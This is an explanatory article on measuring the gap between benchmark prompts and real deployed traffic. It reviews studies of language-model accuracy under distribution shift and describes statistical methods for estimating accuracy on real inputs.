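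*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a similar result from another trial with laypeople. Participants judged how urgently a case needed care, before and after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Ada raised their accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT left it almost unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after). With ChatGPT, their accuracy on cases they could safely treat at home fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. One plausible reason for Ada's advantage is that it asks a structured series of questions, so the user doesn't have to know what to mention.

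People with medical training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. Those using a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This is consistent with the British result, because medical students know which findings matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. The trial suggests that a hospital shouldn't apply the figures for the general public to its own staff.

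Most of the available tests of newer products don't involve real users. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote the 60 cases in that test, so patients' incomplete messages can't explain the errors. A closer successor to the British study, described in a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, compares laypeople using the Chinese model DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine.

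### Models trained on one group's prompts and used by another

WildChat collects prompts that people wrote for their own purposes, rather than while acting as patients in medical scenarios. Its makers gave users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to record the conversations, and kept the time and approximate location of each one. The original release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the collection has since grown to 3.2 million. Its users chose to try a free public service, so they may not resemble the staff of a particular firm.

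Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat for the experiment on mismatched training data mentioned at the start, which they call LENS. They divided 479,000 English prompts, each the first message of a conversation, by date, user type and place. User type depended on how early someone started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. They then fine-tuned three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on prompts from different divisions and the replies OpenAI's models had given. This produced 81 fine-tuned models.

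In each of 192 settings, a mismatched model and a matched one answered the same 100 prompts. The matched model had trained on prompts from the same division as the test, but not on the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

| What differed | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

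The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average of the first column. It doesn't measure how much worse the losing replies were. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 factual questions correctly, but the judge always prefers one model's layout. The other model could lose nearly every comparison despite being equally accurate.

The three rows also measure different things. To test prompts from month 5, for example, Seegmiller and Preum trained the mismatched model on months 0 to 2 and the matched one on months 0 to 5. About half of the matched model's training prompts came from the same months as the mismatched model's, and only about a sixth came from month 5. For types of user and places, all of the matched model's training prompts came from the same division as the test prompts, so it isn't surprising that time shows a much smaller gap. Leaving out ties, the mismatched model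 lost 54% of the comparisons over time.

### Whether repeated prompts inflated the gap

A gap of 88 to 1 between two versions of the same small model is very large. Prompts from different types of user were on average slightly more alike than prompts from different months on Seegmiller and Preum's main measure of distance, yet the loss rate between user types was twice as high. So something other than the distance between the prompts must be affecting the results.

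One possible explanation is that the matched model was trained on near-copies of the test prompts. The heaviest users often sent the same template with small changes. When the researchers read a sample by hand, they found several copies of one template, a request for a very short reply to a message. The examples in the appendix suggest similar repetition within places. Both prompts shown in full from Pennsylvania's training data are requests for a script about American college sport, and requests for a "vividly detailed" story appear twice in the prompts from Massachusetts. A few persistent users could account for much of a place's data.

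Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but that wouldn't remove copies of a template with one word changed. They don't describe removing near-duplicates or keeping each person's prompts together in either the training set or the test set. If one person's prompts were in both sets, the matched model could have learned how OpenAI's model replied to that person's template. That would have given it an advantage on the test that it wouldn't have with new users of the same type.

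Some evidence counts against this explanation. If templates caused most of the gap, it should be far wider for heavy users than for light ones, who sent more varied prompts. But the loss rates for types of user vary little from one setting to the next, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Language may have contributed to the gap between places, since one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French. Rerunning the tests with near-duplicates removed and users kept apart would show how much of the gap is real.

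Even if the whole drop in accuracy is real, it was measured on small models that were instruction-tuned on data from a narrow group of users. A firm that fine-tunes a small model on one department's prompts for use in another should take the result seriously. A large commercial model would probably lose less accuracy because it was trained on far more varied prompts.

### One question spread over several messages

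Chatbot users often add details as they go along, whereas benchmark prompts usually contain everything at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, isolated the effect of this difference. They split complete benchmark prompts into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. The prompts covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and grade-school maths. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete prompts.

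When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm and most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages. Models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it even when later messages contradicted it. Laban and colleagues found that a model's best attempts were only a little worse than before, but its results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

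This is much better controlled than the medical trial because the task, the information and the right answer all stay the same. But the users were simulated. Real people might notice a mistake and correct it, or might give worse information than the simulation did.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer conversations in which a model has to use tools (programs such as a weather service or a document editor). Its benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four tasks each. Some messages combine several simple requests, some rely on details from earlier in the conversation, and some are only small talk.

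None of the 57 models tested completed all four tasks correctly in more than 15% of the conversations. One mistake fails the whole conversation, so accuracy on individual tasks was higher. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61.0% of them right.

| Model | First task right | Fourth task right | All tasks, average | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.1% | 50.4% | 61.0% | 14.5% |
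| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.1% | 39.1% | 49.1% | 5.9% |

If Gemini's mistakes on the four tasks were independent, it would get all four right in about 13% of conversations, close to its actual score. The fall in accuracy from the first task to the fourth is more informative. Later tasks depend more on what came before, and no model got more than half of them right when the missing detail was several messages back. Accuracy also fell by as much as 30% when the user kept switching between kinds of request.

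The models were especially poor at recognising when they should ask for missing information, a weakness that would also hurt a patient who forgets to mention when their headache started. Gemini recognised this in 52.3% of the cases where it should have asked, and GPT-5 in 31.6%. The models often called a tool anyway, using the details they had.

Despite the title, the conversations come from language models, which Yu and colleagues had imitate patterns of behaviour found in real users' logs. The researchers then checked and corrected the conversations by hand. WildToolBench also has no version of the same tasks with every detail stated, so it shows that such conversations are hard but doesn't measure how much they lower accuracy. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

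### Typos, informal style and vague wording

The way people write can change a model's advice. In *The Medium Is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical content, by adding typos and extra spaces or by making the language more hesitant or more dramatic. The four models they tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. This is a clear case of covariate shift, since the right advice doesn't depend on how the patient writes. The effect is much smaller than the losses from missing information, but it could matter in a service that handles many patients, because it pushes the advice in one direction.

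Vague wording seems to reduce accuracy more. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, gave GPT-4o 369,837 questions, reworded each one six times and counted how many versions the model got wrong. They then looked for features of the questions that were associated with more errors.

| Feature of the question | Odds of falling in a higher-error group, relative to questions without it |
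|---|---|
| Lacks specific details | 2.4 times |
| Has complicated clauses | 1.8 times |
| Uses words like "it" that refer to something else | 1.2 times |
| Uses rare words | 1.1 times |
| Belongs to a specialist domain | 1.0 times |

Rare words and specialist subjects made little difference here, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the errors on medical jargon described earlier. The paper's "real-world queries" come from 13 question-answering benchmarks, whose writers usually supply enough context to make specialist terms clear. The table therefore provides little evidence about shorthand used only within one hospital ward. The figures are also correlations, and vague questions could be harder for other reasons. Watson and colleagues call all the errors hallucinations, although a model that gives a wrong answer to a vague question may well have answered a different question from the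 one the user meant.

### Current models on real prompts

Newer models can do very well on messages from real users. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) picked 270 requests for computer security and privacy advice from WildChat and ran each one ten times through each of five models. GPT-5.5 gave "good enough" replies to 98% of the prompts, while Llama 4, an open-weight model, did so for 47%. The three commercial models among the five also scored the replies, using checklists that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro drafted and two researchers revised.

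So a strong model can still answer prompts from the public well, and the choice of model can matter more than the source of the prompts. But the researchers excluded prompts that were too vague to interpret, which are the ones a model is most likely to misread. They also treated each prompt as a separate question, which was reasonable for this subject because only 10 of the 171 security prompts they checked depended on the rest of the conversation. They had no matching set of expert-written questions, so the 98% measures quality on real prompts, not how much quality fell.

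The commercial models also sometimes gave contradictory advice when they received the same prompt again, even on prompts where they usually did well. Their high average scores hid these contradictions. A user who asks once sees only one reply and can't know that another attempt would have produced the opposite advice.

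## How to measure the distance between benchmark prompts and deployed traffic

A customer can compare a benchmark's prompts with their own traffic before anyone has graded the model's answers. This takes little work because it needs only the inputs. The comparison shows which kinds of input the benchmark doesn't cover, but it usually can't show how far accuracy will fall.

The procedure has four steps:

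1. Take a random sample of prompts from each source, ideally about 1,000.
2. Compare the samples by content (what the prompts are about) and by form (what kind of task they set, how long they are and what they leave out).
3. Run the same comparison on two random halves of one source, with as many prompts in each half as in the samples.
4. List the kinds of input that are common in the traffic but rare or absent in the benchmark.

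The third step is necessary because two samples from the same source never match exactly. The distance between the halves shows how much difference chance alone produces. This baseline is low because both halves contain the same users and weeks, so it also helps to compare two separate months of traffic.

The traffic sample should come from the customer's own logs if possible. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. People used the LMSYS site mainly to test models, so its conversations are shorter and contain more odd cases and ill-defined tasks. WildChat is closer to everyday use, but neither collection is likely to resemble messages from a hospital ward.

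### Labelling prompts by topic, intent and form

Labelling each prompt and counting the labels gives the comparison that is easiest to interpret. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) did this in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*. They compared about 6,000 real questions from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ClimateQ&A, a climate chatbot for the French public, with about 3,000 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks.

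A language model labelled each question by topic, intent (what the user wants done) and the form of answer the user expects. There were 25 topics, 38 intents and 38 answer forms. A question could have up to three labels of each type, weighted by relevance. For example, three topics would have weights of a half, a third and a sixth, from most to least relevant.

Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real questions. About 60% of benchmark questions were requests for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real users' questions. Real users more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. They also tended to need paragraphs or lists, while most benchmark questions called for a short value, a brief statement or a choice between options.

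Climate policy made up about 15% of the real questions but almost none of the benchmark. Getting all of those questions wrong instead of right would lower a model's accuracy on real traffic by about 15 points but hardly change its benchmark score. The fourth step is therefore useful even without any estimate of accuracy.

Adding the missing topics alone wouldn't fix the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, the differences in intent and form remained. The three sets of real questions had very similar topics (a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions) but differed more in intent. For instance, WildChat and LMSYS users wanted help with writing more often than ClimateQ&A users did.

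ClimaQA tests graduate-level climate science, so its mismatch with the public's questions isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem if someone uses the score to choose a chatbot for the public. The results also depend on model-generated labels and on a list of topics that the researchers refined by hand.

Labelling misses any difference the labels don't cover. For example, none of these labels would record that a cardiologist wrote "MS" without explaining it. For specialist traffic, it makes sense to add a label for whether an outsider could answer the prompt without asking for more information.

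Two sources can also match in topic and form but differ in difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) places each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, then measures how much of the benchmark would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match the target. It proves that this measure sets an upper limit on how much a benchmark can distort the performance difference between two models. But a customer usually can't tell how hard their prompts are for a model without grading some of its answers.

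### Which concepts a benchmark activates inside a model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal states instead of a hand-written list of topics. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks down the model's vector for each token into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as English football or palindromes, and another program labels it.

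To measure how well a benchmark covers a concept, Bohacek and colleagues average the concept's activation over the tokens of each question and add up these averages. They then divide by the average total for all concepts, so a score of 1 means average coverage. The scores were stable when they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.025.

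Using Llama 3.1 8B and ten common benchmarks, they found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that were missing from all ten. One was labelled "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and another "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". The second seems to fit the earlier point that benchmarks rarely test whether a model will ask for a missing detail. However, the method analyses the benchmarks' questions, and a concept like this would mostly appear in replies.

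The results for SWE-bench, the family of programming tests that includes SWE-bench Verified, are easier to check. Compilation and computer security were among its least covered concepts, and none of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

This method can't detect a concept that the model doesn't represent. A firm's private definition of an active customer probably has no feature of its own, so the method wouldn't reveal that the benchmark fails to test it. A concept missing from the benchmark matters only if it occurs in the traffic. Bohacek and colleagues compare benchmarks with the model's whole list of concepts, but the firm could score a sample of its traffic in the same way and look for concepts that are active there and missing from the benchmark.

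### MAUVE, word overlap and perplexity

Other measures reduce the comparison to one number. MAUVE was originally a way to compare machine-written text with human text. It turns each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and sorts the embeddings from both samples into clusters. It then compares the share of each sample that falls in each cluster. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean the samples are more alike.

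BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in one text sample also occur in another. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model assigns each token in the text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

Seegmiller and Preum used all three in LENS, their experiment on models trained on one group's WildChat prompts and tested on another's. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts and used 72 pairs of random samples as the baseline.

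| What differed | MAUVE | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.010 |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.019 |

MAUVE separated the groups from the random samples most clearly. Perplexity barely separated them, and prompts from a different type of user had slightly lower perplexity than random ones. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. True perplexity is never below 1, so the published figures must be on some other scale.

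Perplexity also misses the kind of input that causes many misdirected answers. "How many active customers do we have?" is an ordinary sentence with low perplexity under any model, whatever the company means by "active". Word overlap has a similar weakness, because "MS" counts as a match whichever disease it refers to. It can also exaggerate differences, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have no words in common.

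MAUVE scores are hard to compare between studies. The original paper, *MAUVE* (2021), reports that the number of clusters and a scaling constant can change the score, although the ranking of the sources being compared stays nearly the same. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival measure in *SOL*, found that the score also depends on the number of texts. With the usual rule for choosing the number of clusters, it still hadn't settled at 5,000 texts. These differences are easy to avoid by using the same settings and sample sizes for the baseline. The baseline can also vary by task, as in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which gives scores for real users of 0.92 on coding and 0.96 on writing.

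MAUVE scores also depend on the choice of embedding. If the embedding comes from the last token of a text, MAUVE can miss changes near the beginning, where a user might put an instruction. LENS avoids this problem by averaging over all the tokens. But when Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless marker into texts at a rate of 10%, the MAUVE score with averaged embeddings was already close to zero, so it couldn't distinguish moderate damage from severe damage. The score of 0.05 between places therefore shows a clear difference, but it doesn't show that places differ many times more than months do.

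Average similarity between prompts needs a baseline. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Measured by shared words, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Embeddings gave almost the same figures. This is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks, because real queries cover so many subjects that they may not resemble one another much either. Kaur also points out that the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they are meant to differ from ordinary use.

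### Whether a larger distance means a larger loss

In LENS, prompts from different types of user were closer together than prompts from different periods, with a MAUVE of 0.61 against 0.54, yet the loss rate across user types was about twice as high. The tests over time were milder, as explained earlier, but ranking the two comparisons by distance alone would have put their loss rates in the wrong order.

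Distance predicted losses better within each kind of shift than across different kinds. For shifts over time, both the distance and the losses grew as the training and test prompts got further apart in time. For shifts between places, Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88% for shifts between places.

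Older studies also give mixed results on how well distance predicts the fall in performance. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 distance measures across 130 cases in which a model moved to a new kind of text. Measures that used embeddings of words in context predicted the fall best, though simple word counts were also reliable. But these cases covered only three tasks, including sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) covered more tasks and found that the strength of the relationship depended on the task. The rank correlation between distance in word use and the fall in performance was 0.43 for sentiment analysis but about zero for question answering.

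These measures count every difference between benchmark prompts and deployed traffic, including those that don't affect whether the model is right. A change from formal to casual English might alter thousands of words with little effect on accuracy, while one undefined abbreviation could cause a wrong answer.

### The largest gap that a distance allows

One general guarantee uses the total variation distance, D. This is the largest difference, across all possible sets of inputs, between a set's share of the benchmark and its share of the traffic. If a set makes up 5% of the benchmark and 70% of the traffic, and no other set differs by more, D is 0.65. D is 0 when the benchmark and the traffic contain the same inputs in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

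Let B(x) be how often input x occurs in the benchmark and T(x) how often it occurs in the traffic. As before, c(x) is the chance that the model gets x right. If that chance is the same in both places, then

benchmark accuracy − traffic accuracy = sum over all x of [B(x) − T(x)] × c(x)

This gap is largest when the model is always right on inputs that are more common in the benchmark and always wrong on the rest, because only the positive differences in frequency then count, and they count in full. The gap then equals the share of benchmark inputs in the first group minus the share of traffic in that group, which is D. The same argument applies when accuracy is higher on the traffic, so accuracy can't rise or fall by more than D.

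The actual gap can be much smaller. If the model's accuracy on every input is between a low value and a high value, the gap is at most D times the difference between them. In the first section's example, D was 0.65 and the model was 32 points more accurate on general prompts than on specialist ones. The change in mix therefore lowered accuracy by 0.65 × 32 = 20.8 points, compared with the 65 points that the distance alone would allow. If the model had been equally accurate on both kinds of prompt, the change in mix would not have affected its accuracy.

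A benchmark score guarantees nothing about a model's performance on deployed traffic unless the distance between the benchmark prompts and the traffic is limited. Kaur gives the example of a model that produces no harmful replies on a safety benchmark. The model could still fail on a group of inputs that is very rare in the benchmark but makes up nearly all of the traffic.

### Training a classifier to tell the sources apart

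Training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to tell benchmark prompts from deployed traffic gives information about the distance between them. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the method. You label each prompt with its source, shuffle the prompts, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the two sets of prompts come from the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than guessing. With real traffic, each user's prompts should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the classifier may score well just by recognising a user's template.

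The relevant score is balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on benchmark prompts and its accuracy on traffic. The best possible classifier assigns each input to the source in which it is more common. Let A be the set of inputs that are more common in the traffic. The classifier is right on a share T(A) of the traffic and 1 − B(A) of the benchmark, so

best balanced accuracy = [T(A) + 1 − B(A)] / 2 = (1 + D) / 2

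since T(A) − B(A) is D. *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings* (2019) derives the same relation.

If the best possible classifier reaches 55% accuracy, D is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, and a model's accuracy can differ by at most 10 points between the benchmark and the traffic. A model that scores 90% on the benchmark would then score at least 80% on the traffic.

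If a classifier can tell benchmark prompts from deployed traffic with 80% accuracy on an equal mix of the two, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.6. Even if the distance is exactly 0.6, a model that scores 90% on the benchmark could score anywhere from 30% to 100% on the traffic, so the guarantee is almost useless. This is likely to be the usual result for free text. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* that total variation distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

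A high classifier score doesn't show that the model will do badly on deployed traffic. If every benchmark prompt ends with "Answer:", the classifier could separate benchmark prompts from traffic perfectly by looking for that word. You can remove such markers, retrain the classifier, and then read the prompts it most confidently identifies as traffic. These are good candidates for the list of what the benchmark lacks.

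### Why a weak classifier's failure proves nothing

The guarantee applies only to the best possible classifier, and nobody can know whether they have found it. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) explains that any other classifier gives only a lower bound on D. A lower bound can't limit the accuracy gap, because that requires an upper bound on D.

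The estimate can be far too low. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the estimate falls short of the true distance by twice the classifier's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. If your classifier reaches 55% accuracy and the best would reach 75%, you estimate D as 0.1 when it is really 0.5. A customer who relied on that estimate would expect an accuracy gap of at most 10 points when it could be 50. A classifier can therefore show that two sources are far apart, but not that they are close.

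Michel and Näf give an example in which a classifier misses a real difference. They drew 10,000 points from each of two sources that were identical except that 1% of the second came from a different distribution. The classifier did no better than chance with the usual cut-off, which assigns a point to the second source when its estimated probability of coming from there is over 50%. With a 70% cut-off, 75 of the points it assigned to the second source came from there and only 13 came from the first, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

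In this example the true distance is about 0.01, so overall accuracy could change by at most about one point. But if the unusual 1% consisted of every prompt from one hospital ward, the model could get all of them wrong without breaking the guarantee, which covers only average accuracy. The list of missing kinds of input is therefore still needed when the distance is small.

### Why concept shift escapes the guarantee

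The argument assumes that a model is equally likely to answer a given input correctly in both sources, which isn't true under concept shift. Suppose a benchmark and a company's traffic both consist only of the same question about active customers, with the same table attached. The distance between them is zero, and no classifier can tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy. But if the benchmark and the company define "active" differently, a model could score 100% on the benchmark and 0% at the company.

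Wang and colleagues describe a version of the guarantee that allows for this, which adds a term for how much the right answers differ between the sources. For accuracy, it becomes

accuracy gap ≤ D + share of traffic whose right answer has changed

If a fifth of a firm's questions depend on definitions that differ from the benchmark's, the largest possible accuracy gap grows by 20 percentage points. The measures above cannot detect that share because they compare only the inputs. To estimate it, someone who knows the firm's definitions has to read a sample of the prompts and count those whose correct answers would differ under the benchmark's definitions.

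## How to estimate accuracy on deployed inputs

To estimate a model's accuracy on deployed inputs, someone has to check its answers to a few hundred of them. A benchmark score can help predict which of several models will do best on those inputs, but neither the score nor a measure of how much the benchmark's prompts differ from real inputs gives the accuracy itself.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt a benchmark

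ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are benchmarks on which a model names the object in a picture. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, including the source of the pictures and the labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

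The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For a model that scored 78.3% on the original images, the line gives 66.7%, and the actual result was 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues attribute the fall to slightly harder images rather than to developers' years of tuning against the original ones. Newer models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost less accuracy than older ones. When the researchers built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost exactly regained their original accuracy. A small difference in how people chose the images was therefore enough to move accuracy by about 11 points, and a hospital's notes differ from a benchmark far more than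 that.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models under other shifts, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photos from cameras in new places. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch out the values near 0% and 100%, a straight line often predicted a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the new ImageNet set and 98.4% on the satellite images.

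This pattern isn't mathematically necessary, because the guarantee based on total variation distance allows two models with the same benchmark score to differ widely in accuracy on deployed inputs. The pattern was weaker in some of the tests, including one of wildlife models trained from scratch, where the line explained only 53.6% of the variation. It was also weaker for tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data and whose staining and imaging were different. Of these tests, that one most resembles a hospital buying a model trained elsewhere.

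A firm that has already scored several models on its own inputs could fit a line relating those scores to the models' benchmark scores, then use it to predict another model's accuracy from its benchmark score. A firm with no labelled inputs can't fit this line, and can only expect models to rank on its inputs in a similar order to their benchmark ranking.

### Why rankings are less reliable for language models

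The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, since accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another. His essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

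Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language models, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. The models in the ImageNot experiment were all trained on the same images, whereas language models are trained on different and often undisclosed text. A weaker model can score higher because its training data included more material similar to the test. Overall scores also combine many tasks, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a comparison can change how the top models rank.

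Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, observe that benchmarks can rank models differently even when they aim to measure similar skills. They fine-tune every model on the task before testing it, which makes the rankings agree more closely. This suits a firm that plans to fine-tune whichever model it buys, but a firm that will use the model as supplied needs to know how the models compare before this fine-tuning.

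Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, scored 23 open-weight language models on four common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what somebody falsely believes. The benchmark scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the tasks, and they poorly predicted how well a model recognised sarcasm. Revised versions of the benchmarks, meant to fix known flaws, predicted no better. But some of the tasks have as few as 31 questions, so chance could explain part of the mismatch between benchmark and task scores.

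*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 149 teams built agents for running and maintaining industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public test, and the organisers also ran a hidden one. For the 20 teams compared on planning, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. For the 13 teams compared on carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. The paper also cites the ImageNet experiment as evidence that rankings don't carry over to a new test, though in that experiment they did.

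Sometimes only the top of the ranking is stable. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested how well models add statements that record what a program is doing. The same two models led in every programming language, but their scores and the order of the models below them varied.

A benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist models, but it is less useful for predicting where a model will fail. In the medical trial described earlier, exam scores hardly correlated with users' results across scenarios.

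### How the mix of prompts changes the ranking

A ranking can change even if every model is exactly as good at each kind of prompt as it was on the benchmark. In the first section's example, one model got 92% of general prompts and 60% of specialist prompts right, while its rival got 88% and 80%. If specialist prompts make up a share s of the total, the two models have equal accuracy when

92 − 32s = 88 − 8s

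which gives s = 4/24, or about 17%. The first model wins on the benchmark, where 5% of the prompts are specialist, but any customer with more than 17% specialist traffic should choose the rival. A customer doesn't need to know their mix precisely to make this choice, only whether it is above or below 17%.

Near-copies in a benchmark also affect the weight each question gets. If ten prompts are almost the same question, that question counts ten times, even if nobody decided it matters more than the others. Ailem and colleagues found that models' results on different prompts are correlated, partly because some prompts have similar meanings or trigger the same failures. Accounting for these correlations can change model rankings on major benchmarks.

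### Labelling a random sample of real inputs

The most direct way to estimate accuracy is to take real inputs from recent logs, sort them into slices, and draw some at random from each slice. Random sampling matters because staff who choose examples themselves tend to remember the strange ones and the complaints.

A specialist should read the input and write down the question the sender meant before anyone sees the model's reply. For the heart clinic's message about pregnancy and "severe MS", a cardiologist would write that MS means mitral stenosis. If the specialist read the reply first, a fluent account of multiple sclerosis could make that reading seem natural. When the specialist can't tell what the sender meant, they can ask the sender. If a colleague of the sender couldn't have known either, the right reply was probably a request for clarification, and the label should reflect that.

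The specialist then judges whether the reply correctly answers the question they wrote down. If a second specialist independently labels part of the sample, disagreements between the two show how much the result depends on who labels it. In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues also recommend using representative data and analysing errors.

If a share p of n labelled replies is right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

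1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Labelled replies | Right | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | ±9.5 points | 52.5% to 71.5% |
| 400 | 62% | ±4.8 points | 57.2% to 66.8% |
| 1,600 | 62% | ±2.4 points | 59.6% to 64.4% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A hundred labels are enough to show that a published score of 90% doesn't hold on this traffic, but not to choose between two models of similar quality.

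The formula is unreliable when nearly all the replies are right or nearly all are wrong. If a small slice has 20 labelled replies and all of them are right, the formula gives a margin of zero. An exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range of 83% to 100%.

The formula also treats every reply as independent. If the 400 inputs come from 40 people who sent ten each, one person's unusual abbreviation could cause ten errors. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same person widens the margin from 4.8 points to 6.6. It is better to draw inputs from as many people as possible.

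The slice formula then gives overall accuracy. For the customer in the first section's example, 120 general and 280 specialist labels would give an estimate of 59.1%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. You can label extra cases from a rare but important slice if you still weight that slice by its share of the traffic rather than its share of the sample.

Comparing two models takes fewer labels if both answer the same inputs. Suppose one model gets 62% of 400 inputs right and another gets 57%. With a separate sample for each model, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 6.8 points, so it could be due to chance. If the models share one sample, the difference depends only on the inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the first model is right on 50 inputs and only the second is right on 30, the margin is 4.4 points, so the first model is probably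 better.

### Reusing the benchmark's labels

A customer who can't afford many labels might try to reuse the benchmark's. Importance weighting gives each benchmark result more weight if that kind of input is more common in the traffic. With T(x) and B(x) again standing for how often an input occurs in the traffic and in the benchmark,

estimated accuracy on traffic = average over benchmark prompts of [T(x) / B(x)] × result

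where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the first section's example, general prompts make up 95% of the benchmark and 30% of the traffic, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Specialist prompts get a weight of 0.70/0.05, which is 14. This gives 69.6%, as before.

Free text doesn't come with such shares, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of benchmark and traffic prompts can supply the weights. If it gives a prompt a 90% probability of coming from the traffic, its weight is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

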